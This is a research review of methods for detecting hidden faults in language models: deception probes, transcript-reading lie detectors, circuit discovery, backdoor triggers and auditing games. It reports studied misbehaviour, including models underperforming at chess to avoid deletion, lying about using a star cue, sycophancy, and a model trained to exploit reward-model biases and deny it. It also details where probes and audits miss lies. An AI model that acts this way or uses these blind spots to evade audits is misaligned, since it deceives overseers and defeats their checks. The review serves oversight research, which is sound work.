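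Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 made it better at catching a model that denies what it knows, but worse at catching lies about insider trading. A user who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect therefore can't tell which layer to use. Reversing the probe's scores would turn a result of 0.12 into 0.88, but the user would need labelled examples to know that the scores should be reversed.

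A probe with a good AUROC on a new kind of lie may still be useless at a fixed threshold. The layer-40 probe usually scored false denials of knowledge higher than honest replies to the same sort of question, but it flagged none of the 139 denials at the 1% threshold, which was set on ordinary chats.

The activations contain the information needed to detect these lies. For each of their ten test datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, which hadn't seen those lies, averaged 0.689. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested small neural networks instead of linear probes. Larger networks were better at detecting kinds of lie they had not been trained on, but reading more of the model's layers did not always help.

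So the difficulty is choosing the right direction without examples of the lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what affects the choice. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7% and the factual statements 2.5%. The layer matters more in other parts of the table above, but two of their three datasets correspond to the table's first two rows, where it hardly matters.

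Probes seem to transfer better between some kinds of lie than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In base models, which have not yet been trained to be chatbots, the directions for sycophantic lies and the other kinds were more similar. A probe may therefore stop detecting a kind of lie after a developer retrains the model.

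### Detectors that read the transcript

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to read one of their own transcripts and answer the question "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no. Unlike a linear probe, this method changes the model's weights and outputs its answer as text.

They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings that encourage a model to lie. In one, the system prompt contains a warning that the model's makers will delete it if its chess rating exceeds 1200, and the model then chooses a worse move than it does without the warning. In another, the prompt contains examples in which the right answer has a star next to it. The model then picks a wrong answer because it has a star, and gives a reason that doesn't mention the star.

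The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types they were trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without retraining. Neither longer training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap.

Whether a detector caught a new kind of lie seemed to depend on how similar that lie looked to the ones it was trained on. A detector trained on models that falsely denied one ability did well on the chess lies, where the model also pretended to be less able than it was. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies in role-play.

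When the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, whether a transcript contained a lie, it achieved an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without retraining. Models generally did better at this when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves.

But the score may overstate how well Qwen detects lies. In some settings the system prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, so anyone who reads the prompt can find the lie. The labels also came from another language model, GPT-5, which read the transcripts along with some extra information. GPT-5 agreed with a human on 53 of 65 checked examples (82%). An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to matching GPT-5's labels about 93% of the time, if the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width and half the cases are lies. Qwen would then agree with GPT-5 more often than the human did, so part of its score may come from the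 two language models judging transcripts alike.

Some lies also can't be detected from the transcript alone, however large the model reading it. In Liars' Bench, the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", is a lie in one transcript and honest in another, depending on whether the model being tested knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues note that a language model reading the transcripts was the benchmark's best detector overall, but couldn't detect these lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that methods that use activations might do better than theirs, though such methods have trouble with new kinds of lie.

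### Searching for what lies have in common

Several attempts in 2026 tried to keep probes from learning features peculiar to their training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted what a probe can use. They took examples of role-played deception and found the 100 directions along which the activations vary most, known as principal components. They then trained the probe on only a few of these:

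s = Σ_{k in S} w_k·(u_k·a) + b

where u_k is the k-th component and S is the chosen set. To choose S, a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and described the difference. It then rated how likely that difference was to matter for other kinds of deception, and the researchers kept the 19 components with the top rating.

The table compares this with an ordinary probe and with a choice of components made by using labelled examples of the new lie, all on Llama-3.1-8B:

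| New kind of deception | Ordinary probe | Chosen from descriptions | Chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Only the first two methods can be used without examples of the new kind of lie. Choosing from descriptions closed 78% of the gap for insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance. The third test, in which the model confirms an earlier false report, left little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

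Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used characters instead. They asked a model to answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. With v_p as the average activations for character p, the difference between the groups gives a direction

d = (average v_p of the deceptive characters) − (average v_p of the honest ones)

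and a reply's score is its activations projected onto d. This requires no labelled lies. The researchers also trained probes on the three main directions along which the characters differ. On two small Llama models, these probes did better than ordinary ones for most pairs of training and test datasets, though sometimes worse when both came from the same dataset.

Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on larger models. The original characters lie by controlling what they disclose, and on Llama-3.3-70B the direction derived from them was poor at detecting false denials of knowledge. The researchers therefore added ten characters, such as a witness who pretends to have forgotten. The new direction averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen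 it scored 0.453, below the ordinary probes' 0.559.

They then tested whether the direction responds to lying or to the words of a denial. They compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." The direction scored 0.721, which is weak evidence that it detects lying, because about one random direction in 40 scored above 0.733. Training on the new characters had apparently made the direction respond to the words of a denial.

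A second direction did better on these identical sentences. To build it, the researchers put the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They took the difference in average activations between the two sets, which should reflect whether the model can answer the question. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama. It also beat the random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and honest denials still followed different questions, so the score may partly reflect the questions.

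### A test on unseen lies

Al Zami and colleagues designed their new characters after seeing the original ones fail, so the gain on false denials is partly a retrospective result. They acknowledge this, and they also ran a test that was closer to prospective. They finalized their method before reading any of the test data from Aletheia's Quest, a public lie-detection competition. They could score eight of its ten datasets, which came from models trained or instructed to lie.

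The researchers' main detector, the sum of their two directions, averaged an AUROC of 0.657 and would have come 16th among 30 entries. The direction from characters alone scored 0.705. The ordinary probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, scored higher than both, at 0.784, and would have come fifth. The character direction reached 0.799 when the researchers included the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, but they had planned this as a secondary condition. The winning entry among those with access to activations prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

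The new directions also miss most lies when false alarms have to be rare. The researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset so that 1% of its honest replies were flagged, and none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. This test favors the detectors, because someone facing an unknown kind of lie wouldn't have the honest replies needed to set the threshold.

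### Which replies are really lies?

All these scores depend on which replies are labelled as lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have trustworthy labels for the most dangerous kind of deception. They call this strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the insider-trading paper with Goldowsky-Dill.

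Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex or a habit. A stick insect fools predators without planning anything, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, not because it wants its owner to believe something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting out of habit too. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour continues. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a habit.

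The model may also treat a test's scenario as fiction, in which case it may not be trying to deceive anybody. In one popular test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent who has to answer the President's question about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it described its posture and expression as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues showed it prompts from the same collection and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

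A prompt can even change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the role-play tests, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. So Gemini may have been sincere when it said it was Qwen, but a researcher who compared that answer with the one Gemini gives without the prompt would label it a lie.

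Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad or a bad one look good. Suppose a share q of the replies labelled as lies aren't lies. The measured AUROC is then

(1 − q)·A_lie + q·A_other

where A_lie is the detector's AUROC on the real lies and A_other its AUROC on the mislabelled replies. If half the labels are wrong, a perfect detector that treats the mislabelled replies as honest scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. And if 90% of the supposed lies are really role-play, a detector that recognises only role-play scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

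Label errors on this scale may be rare, but smaller ones are common. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after GPT-5 reviewed them, and 46% for one kind of sycophancy. Label errors may therefore partly explain why their detectors scored only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types of lies. Nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the labels, so this possibility doesn't show that the detectors work well.

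Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee that a probe works on new lies. Smith and colleagues point out that the lies must also have something in common inside the model, and they use a chess program to illustrate how this could fail. An opponent can see that the program often plays a certain kind of attack, but the program may choose each move by search, without representing the attack internally. If a model's lies arise in the same way, a probe trained on some of them has no shared internal feature to detect in the others.

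### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think all of them help but none is enough. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues also note that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, so a detector of false statements can miss some deception.

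Researchers can also take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, labelling the response deceptive is fairly safe. Current models also struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But this method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write about it, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising only the deception that the model writes about.

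Researchers can also train a known belief into a model, though they then have to check that the model holds it. Or they can study agents at work, whose actions may contradict their statements. The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they say nobody can currently test it.

Cooney and colleagues combined two of these ideas. They trained 13 models to hold a secret belief and deny it, and checked the chain of thought for the belief. One model believes that its user is a woman. It uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information, although its chain of thought states that it knows. The translation is good evidence of the belief because the translation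 request never mentions gender.

They then compared four detectors on these models and on prompted lies. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector gets right, so 0.5 is guessing. On prompted lies, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the results were:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy |
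|---|---|
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.50 |
| New probe, trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the chain of thought | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage because the researchers had already used the chain of thought to check the beliefs. They recognise that this is circular. To prove that a model is lying, they need some way to detect the lie, so their test can't include lies that none of their methods can detect.

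The failure of the other three is harder to dismiss, because bad labels seem less likely here than in earlier tests. The new probe still worked when a model got the secret about gender from a prompt rather than from training, so training the model to lie seems to have made the probe fail. But real deception might also arise through training, and these models may be closer to it than a model that obeys an instruction to lie.

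Smith and colleagues still think progress is possible. Biologists have found good evidence of sophisticated deception in primates and in birds of the crow family, and Smith and colleagues expect that researchers could in principle recognise it in AI systems too. They are pessimistic about today's test cases. They are most hopeful about agents in complex environments, where researchers can compare what the model says with more of its behaviour, and about research into how a model's beliefs change with its context.

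Cooney and colleagues are also somewhat encouraged that, across 31 open models, all four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies in more capable models. They think probes may still be useful alongside other auditing tools, because that use requires only a moderate signal. But they think probes are far from being able to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that a model has no hidden goal.

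### What silence from a probe is worth

Testing a probe on a kind of lie that was left out of its training set is partly prospective, but researchers still need confirmed examples of that kind of lie to calculate a score. They have no confirmed examples of strategic deception by a capable model, so they can't tell what share of it a probe would catch. Running the probe on ordinary conversations gives a good estimate of its false positive rate if nearly all of them are honest, but not of how many lies it misses.

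Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. A deception probe with a 1% false positive rate raises no alarm. If the probe catches 95% of such lies, the chance of a lie falls to 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.6%. If it catches half of them, the chance is still about 5%. If it flags these lies no more often than honest replies, the chance stays at 10%. The investigator sees no alarm in any of these cases and doesn't know which detection rate applies.

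An alarm is easier to act on because investigators can examine the reply that triggered it. They can compare the reply with what the model did, look for evidence in the model's reasoning, and perhaps confirm a lie that could serve as a test case for other probes. Smith and colleagues expect that a probe that worked fairly well would help build evidence this way. Until then, they argue, developers need some proof that the probe works before taking a step as costly as pausing a model's release, especially if the alarm is their only evidence.

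## Does circuit discovery reveal anything the researcher did not already suspect?

Circuit discovery does not require examples of a fault, whereas training a deception probe requires examples of deception. Researchers try to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and work out what each part does, so they could discover a mechanism that nobody had thought of. But they still have to choose which behaviour to trace.

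### Tracing one sentence through GPT-2

In the best-known example, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does it. Their procedure has four steps:

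1. Choose a behaviour. GPT-2 prefers the right name to the other one in 99.3% of cases.
2. Write paired prompts. Each prompt gets a partner with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer.
3. Choose a metric. Theirs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the score a model gives a word before turning the scores into probabilities. It averages 3.56.
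4. Swap activations. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the activations of one part with those from the partner prompt. If the metric changes a lot, the part matters.

The last step is called activation patching. With m for the metric and a for the activations of the part, it measures

effect(a) = m(original prompt, with a set to a_partner) − m(original prompt)

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a finer version of this method, which changes only what one part of the model sends along chosen connections. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

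The swapping produced surprises, but they were about how GPT-2 does something the researchers already knew it could do. When they disabled all the main heads that copy the name, the metric fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Two heads made the right answer less likely.

The first three steps all require the researcher to know the behaviour already, and the choice of partner prompts affects the result especially strongly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, point out that the partner prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt only replaces a name with a random one, the method searches for parts that choose the right name over a random name, not for everything that helps produce the right name. A part with identical activations in both prompts has a measured effect of exactly zero, whatever it does elsewhere.

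Suppose an investigator traces how Anthropic's sleeper agent writes code, using pairs of prompts that all give the year as 2023. A component that reacts only to 2024 scores zero, and the investigator finds a circuit for ordinary coding. Pairs that contrast 2023 with 2024 would reveal the component, but the investigator would have to suspect the trigger to write them on purpose.

### What ACDC and attribution patching automate

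Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the swapping but not the steps before it. The user still supplies the behaviour, the prompts and the metric, and decides how finely to divide the network. Their program, ACDC, starts with the whole network G as its current circuit H. It goes through the connections from output to input and deletes one for good if

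D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ

D measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the whole network's. Deleting a connection means replacing its activations with those from the partner prompt. The threshold τ determines how small the circuit becomes.

Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects at once from the slope of the metric:

effect(a) ≈ (slope of m at a_original) × (a_partner − a_original)

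The estimate can be wrong when m doesn't change linearly with a. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a until a reaches 1, then stays flat. If a is 3 in the original run and 0 in the partner run, the true effect is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the part is left out of the circuit. Integrated gradients, a version that takes more compute, averages the slope over points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for a third of the range and 0 for the rest, so the average is ⅓ and the estimate is ⅓ × (−3) = −1, which matches the true effect.

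Conmy and colleagues tested the program ACDC on behaviours that people had already analysed. In one, GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that ACDC can replace manual work, but it is a rediscovery. ACDC also pointed to unexpected word positions that help GPT-2 choose between "he" and "she", which was an early sign of something new.

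The program tends to miss parts of a model that work against the right answer, which someone investigating wrong answers would want to see. It didn't find the two heads in GPT-2 that do this when it optimised the logit difference, and found them only at very low thresholds when it compared whole probability distributions.

### Networks with a known circuit

Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits identified by hand that they used to test ACDC may contain unnecessary connections and lack important ones. Researchers can test it more reliably on networks built with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a network's weights, so the circuit is known exactly. On two Tracr networks, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced deleted activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other prompts. An ordinary model has no such program to check against, so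 a researcher can't see which setting works.

InterpBench is closer to ordinary models because its networks learn a known circuit through training. Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this kind on the indirect-object task and measured how well each method ranked the real connections above the others. Ordinary models have no answer key, so there they measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance a circuit retains:

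f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here "nothing" is the network with every part replaced, and f = 1 means the circuit scores the same as the whole model. The last column below averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
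| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients (two versions) | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no swapping) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching matched GPT-2 best, but on the known circuit it ranked real connections below the others more often than not. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples, since it is so slow. The two columns also come from different networks. Still, information flow routes found the known circuit about as well as attribution patching did but matched GPT-2 far worse, so how closely a method matches a model is a poor substitute for testing it against a known circuit.

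Methods have improved since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects helped in a competition using MIB. The organisers had again chosen the tasks and the partner prompts.

### Circuits that fit and still mislead

To test a circuit, researchers have to replace the activations of everything outside it, a step called ablation. The result depends on what they put there. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the circuit from Wang and colleagues in three ways:

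| Replacement for the rest of the network | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activations from a partner prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Values learned to match the model's output | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

The same 26 heads look nearly complete in the first row but well short of complete in the second. The last column is more worrying for explaining faults. GPT-2 picked the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time.

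Circuits found by automated methods also missed most of the model's errors on this task. When average activations replaced those in the rest of the model, the circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though the methods had aimed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. Errors tend to be close calls that a small change can reverse, but the circuits still reproduced errors less often than right answers when Zhang and colleagues compared cases that were equally close.

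A circuit can also outperform the model it is supposed to explain. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occur twice. The logit difference was 2.72 for the circuit and 2.12 for the whole model. When "Mary" occurred three times, it was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

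They traced the circuit's success to the test itself. Ablation removes the signals that would show that "Mary" is repeated, but leaves those from the second "John". Unlike the whole model, the circuit therefore always turns attention away from "John" and gets the right answer.

Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a similar problem when ranking circuits. A faithfulness test can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected wrong rankings, so the changes to the rest of the model at least partly caused the errors.

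The prompts are another source of error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows, by mixing two tasks, that the usual methods can merge two different mechanisms into one circuit. It addresses this by grouping examples according to how the model processes them and then finding a circuit for each group.

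### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

A part of a model may respond perfectly to a fault without helping to cause it. *LLM Forensics* tested this with its language-switching backdoors, training SAEs on the output of attention heads and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both sets of SAEs yielded near-perfect detectors of the French trigger.

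They then removed features when the trigger was present and, separately, added them when it was absent. With one of the attention SAEs, removing features did nothing to stop the switch to French, and adding one produced French in only 1% of cases. With a residual-stream SAE, removing features cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French in 89% of cases. For German, removing residual-stream features also worked, but adding one almost never produced German.

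A developer who found a perfect detector among the attention features might delete it and believe the backdoor was gone. The residual-stream result is much better evidence because it shows that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

### Finding a bias without its label

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object that earlier methods for studying small units of a network "demand that researchers begin with the answer". They build circuits from SAE features, which are easier to interpret than attention heads, and use them to find what a classifier relies on.

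Researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features, inspected each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Using gender labels to choose which 55 features to remove did no better.

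The method used no gender labels, but the people inspecting the features had created the bias themselves, so they would naturally notice a feature that promotes words associated with women. An outsider might well have noticed it too, but would have had more trouble with a subtler cue, such as a phrase that one hospital uses in all its staff biographies. Marks and colleagues did not predict which features they would find, so the result shows that people can remove a bias this way without labels, but doesn't show that they can discover one they don't expect.

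Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to discovery, because nobody chose the behaviours in advance. A program grouped passages of ordinary text by what happened inside the model when it predicted the next word, then found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the model seemed to be continuing a sequence. The circuit for that group combined general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that recognise patterns such as "A3" followed by another "A" and predict "4".

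Marks and colleagues call evaluating these groups and circuits an open problem. Somebody also has to read them and decide which matter. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the text won't appear in any group.

### Surprises in attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) starts from a single prompt. The researchers train a more readable component to imitate the parts of the network that process each word between attention steps. They swap it in for those parts and graph the features that led to the output. Because the graph describes this replacement model, they have to check the results on the original.

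A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a summary of the two papers, Willison (2025) highlights the finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The researchers had chosen the prompts and knew the right answers, but they needed the graphs to see that the circuits were similar.

The poetry example is a clearer surprise. Anthropic's researchers had expected to show that the model writes a rhyming line without planning its ending. Instead, they found that features for possible rhyming words were active before the line began, and that changing those features changed the line. They therefore can't simply have read their own expectation into the graph.

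Even here, the researchers had to know that the model could rhyme and had to give it a couplet to finish. A graph covers only the prompt it comes from. It also leaves out part of the computation that determines where attention heads attend.

### Failures that a circuit predicted

A circuit is more useful for oversight if it helps researchers predict where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues tried this with a circuit in GPT-2 that relies on one name being repeated. They added a sentence to each passage so that both names occurred twice, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of passages, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence used the already repeated name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

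Wang and colleagues knew the task beforehand, but this weakness was not part of the original data. They designed the passages from their understanding of the circuit, though they concede that someone could have found such simple examples without it. They predicted the direction of the effect but not its size.

The circuit's proposed rule is to discard repeated names and output the one that is left, so when both names are repeated, the rule leaves no name to output. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 still favoured the right name with about 89% confidence on their version of these sentences. When "Mary" occurred three times, discarding the most frequent name should have led to "John", but the model's logit difference of 1.23 corresponds to 77% confidence in "Mary". The predicted weakness was real but smaller than the rule implies, so the rule explains only part of what the model does.

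The most convincing case comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which made the circuits about 16 times smaller. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average exceeds a threshold.

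Suppose a typical list is ten tokens long. A flat list has one opening bracket, an average of 1/10 per token, while a nested list has two, an average of 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the flat list's average to about 2/10, and the model would close the list twice. A nested list of 20 tokens would average only 2/20, and the model would close it once.

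Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures. They also tested ordinary models of similar ability, which they had not used to find the circuit, and found that long lists cause errors in them, a fault nobody had planted.

The researchers chose the task from a set of 20 simple ones, and chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple. They present the failures as consequences of the circuit rather than as predictions registered in advance, so it is unclear how many other attacks they considered. Still, the explanation fits closely, since the error on long lists followed the strength of the one internal signal that, in their account of the circuit, records bracket depth.

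### Explaining a fault and searching for one

Circuits seem to work best when somebody already has examples of the fault. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why GPT-2 sometimes chooses the wrong name, so they searched for additions to the 2022 circuit that would reproduce known errors. They then froze the extended circuit and tried it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the 2022 circuit. Similar additions chosen at random reached 41.3% at most.

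The extended circuit chose the wrong name on about 445 of these prompts, and the model was also wrong on 169 of those, or 38%. For the original circuit, the share was about 16%. The comparison shows how much more of the fault the extended circuit captures, although a circuit isn't needed to predict these errors because running the model is just as easy.

The extension also revealed an unexpected cause of errors. The rule from 2022 concerns only names, yet the object being given can influence which name the model chooses. In a prompt with "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads drew from "bone" with what those heads would have drawn from "snack". This kind of change restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the extension had newly reproduced. The researchers don't know which aspect of the object's meaning is responsible. Although this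 was a discovery about the mechanism, it began with a list of wrong answers.

Without such a list, progress is much harder. *LLM Forensics* tries to approximate a blind audit by training SAEs on data without the trigger. Some of the SAEs' features could still make the model write French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts. But the researchers needed prompts with the trigger to select those features, and they conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires such prompts. An auditor who came across the French feature without those prompts would have learned only that the model can write French.

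Gao and colleagues hope people will eventually read circuits straight from the weights, without choosing a task first. This looks feasible for a circuit that closes quotation marks. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some lesser parts add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, so developers can't simply build their largest models this way.

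The bracket example suggests a more practical way to search. A developer could list the behaviours whose failure would do the most harm, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. They could then trace how the model produces each one and work out which inputs would break it. This might reveal failures nobody had seen, as it did for long lists in the bracket example. It would not reveal a harmful behaviour the developer had not listed.

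## Can investigators find a hidden behaviour when they are not told what it is?

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a fault in a model without being told what to look for. A red team trains the fault into the model. A blue team then gets the model and some tools, and has to name the fault within a set time.

The blue team has to decide what to look at, notice something odd, guess what it means and check the guess, whereas a detector tested on labelled data only has to sort cases. The game is still easier than a real audit in one respect, because the blue team usually knows that at least some of the models have a fault, and often what sort of fault it is.

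### A model that exploits its own grader

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective. Chatbots often learn from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers in place of human raters. Anthropic's test model had learned to exploit the systematic mistakes that reward models make, and it concealed that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in the same three stages (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained it on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that put a country's population in brackets. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploit the biases, and finally to deny exploiting them when questioned.

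The second stage of training left out five biases, but the finished model exploited those too. It had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model, as well as particular habits. To win, a blue team has to name that aim, not just notice a symptom such as the odd population figures.

Sheshadri and colleagues report in their paper on AuditBench that three of Anthropic's four teams found a hidden behaviour without being told what it was. This is good evidence that people can find a fault nobody has described to them, but it gives little information about how often they would. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with any success rate from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. The interpretability audit also used an SAE trained on the invented documents, which an outside auditor normally wouldn't have.

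Small differences in training can change how easy the same fault is to find. Auditors sometimes get a model to write the user's next message, because training a model not to confess mostly covers what it writes as the assistant. In Anthropic's original model, this method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, while asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model.

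### Once the answer is public

People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic tried replacing them with AI agents, which can start from scratch every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the rate rose to 42%. The most important tools were interpretability and training data search.

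Anthropic knew the answer its agents were looking for, and it used the same game to develop and test them. It acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative despite its precautions. A second agent had the easier job of building a test for a behaviour that a researcher had described to it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two tasks differ too much for the gap between 13% and 88% to measure how much a description helps, but the gap is in the expected direction.

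The researchers who rebuilt the model also examined it with an SAE. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's turn, they found one that fires where the model exploits a bias, for example when it adds an unnecessary decimal place or recommends a film. They could recognise this because they had the list of biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature fires mostly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might well have ignored it. The researchers say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a blind team.

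In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report a much higher score on the rebuilt model. They trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. When an auditor switches them on, the model reviews its own answer as a second, honest character and marks it PASS or FAIL. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the rest. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to anything. An ordinary Llama model given the same answers flagged only 46.1% of the bad ones, which suggests that the honest character uses something the faulty model had learned and doesn't just spot strange text.

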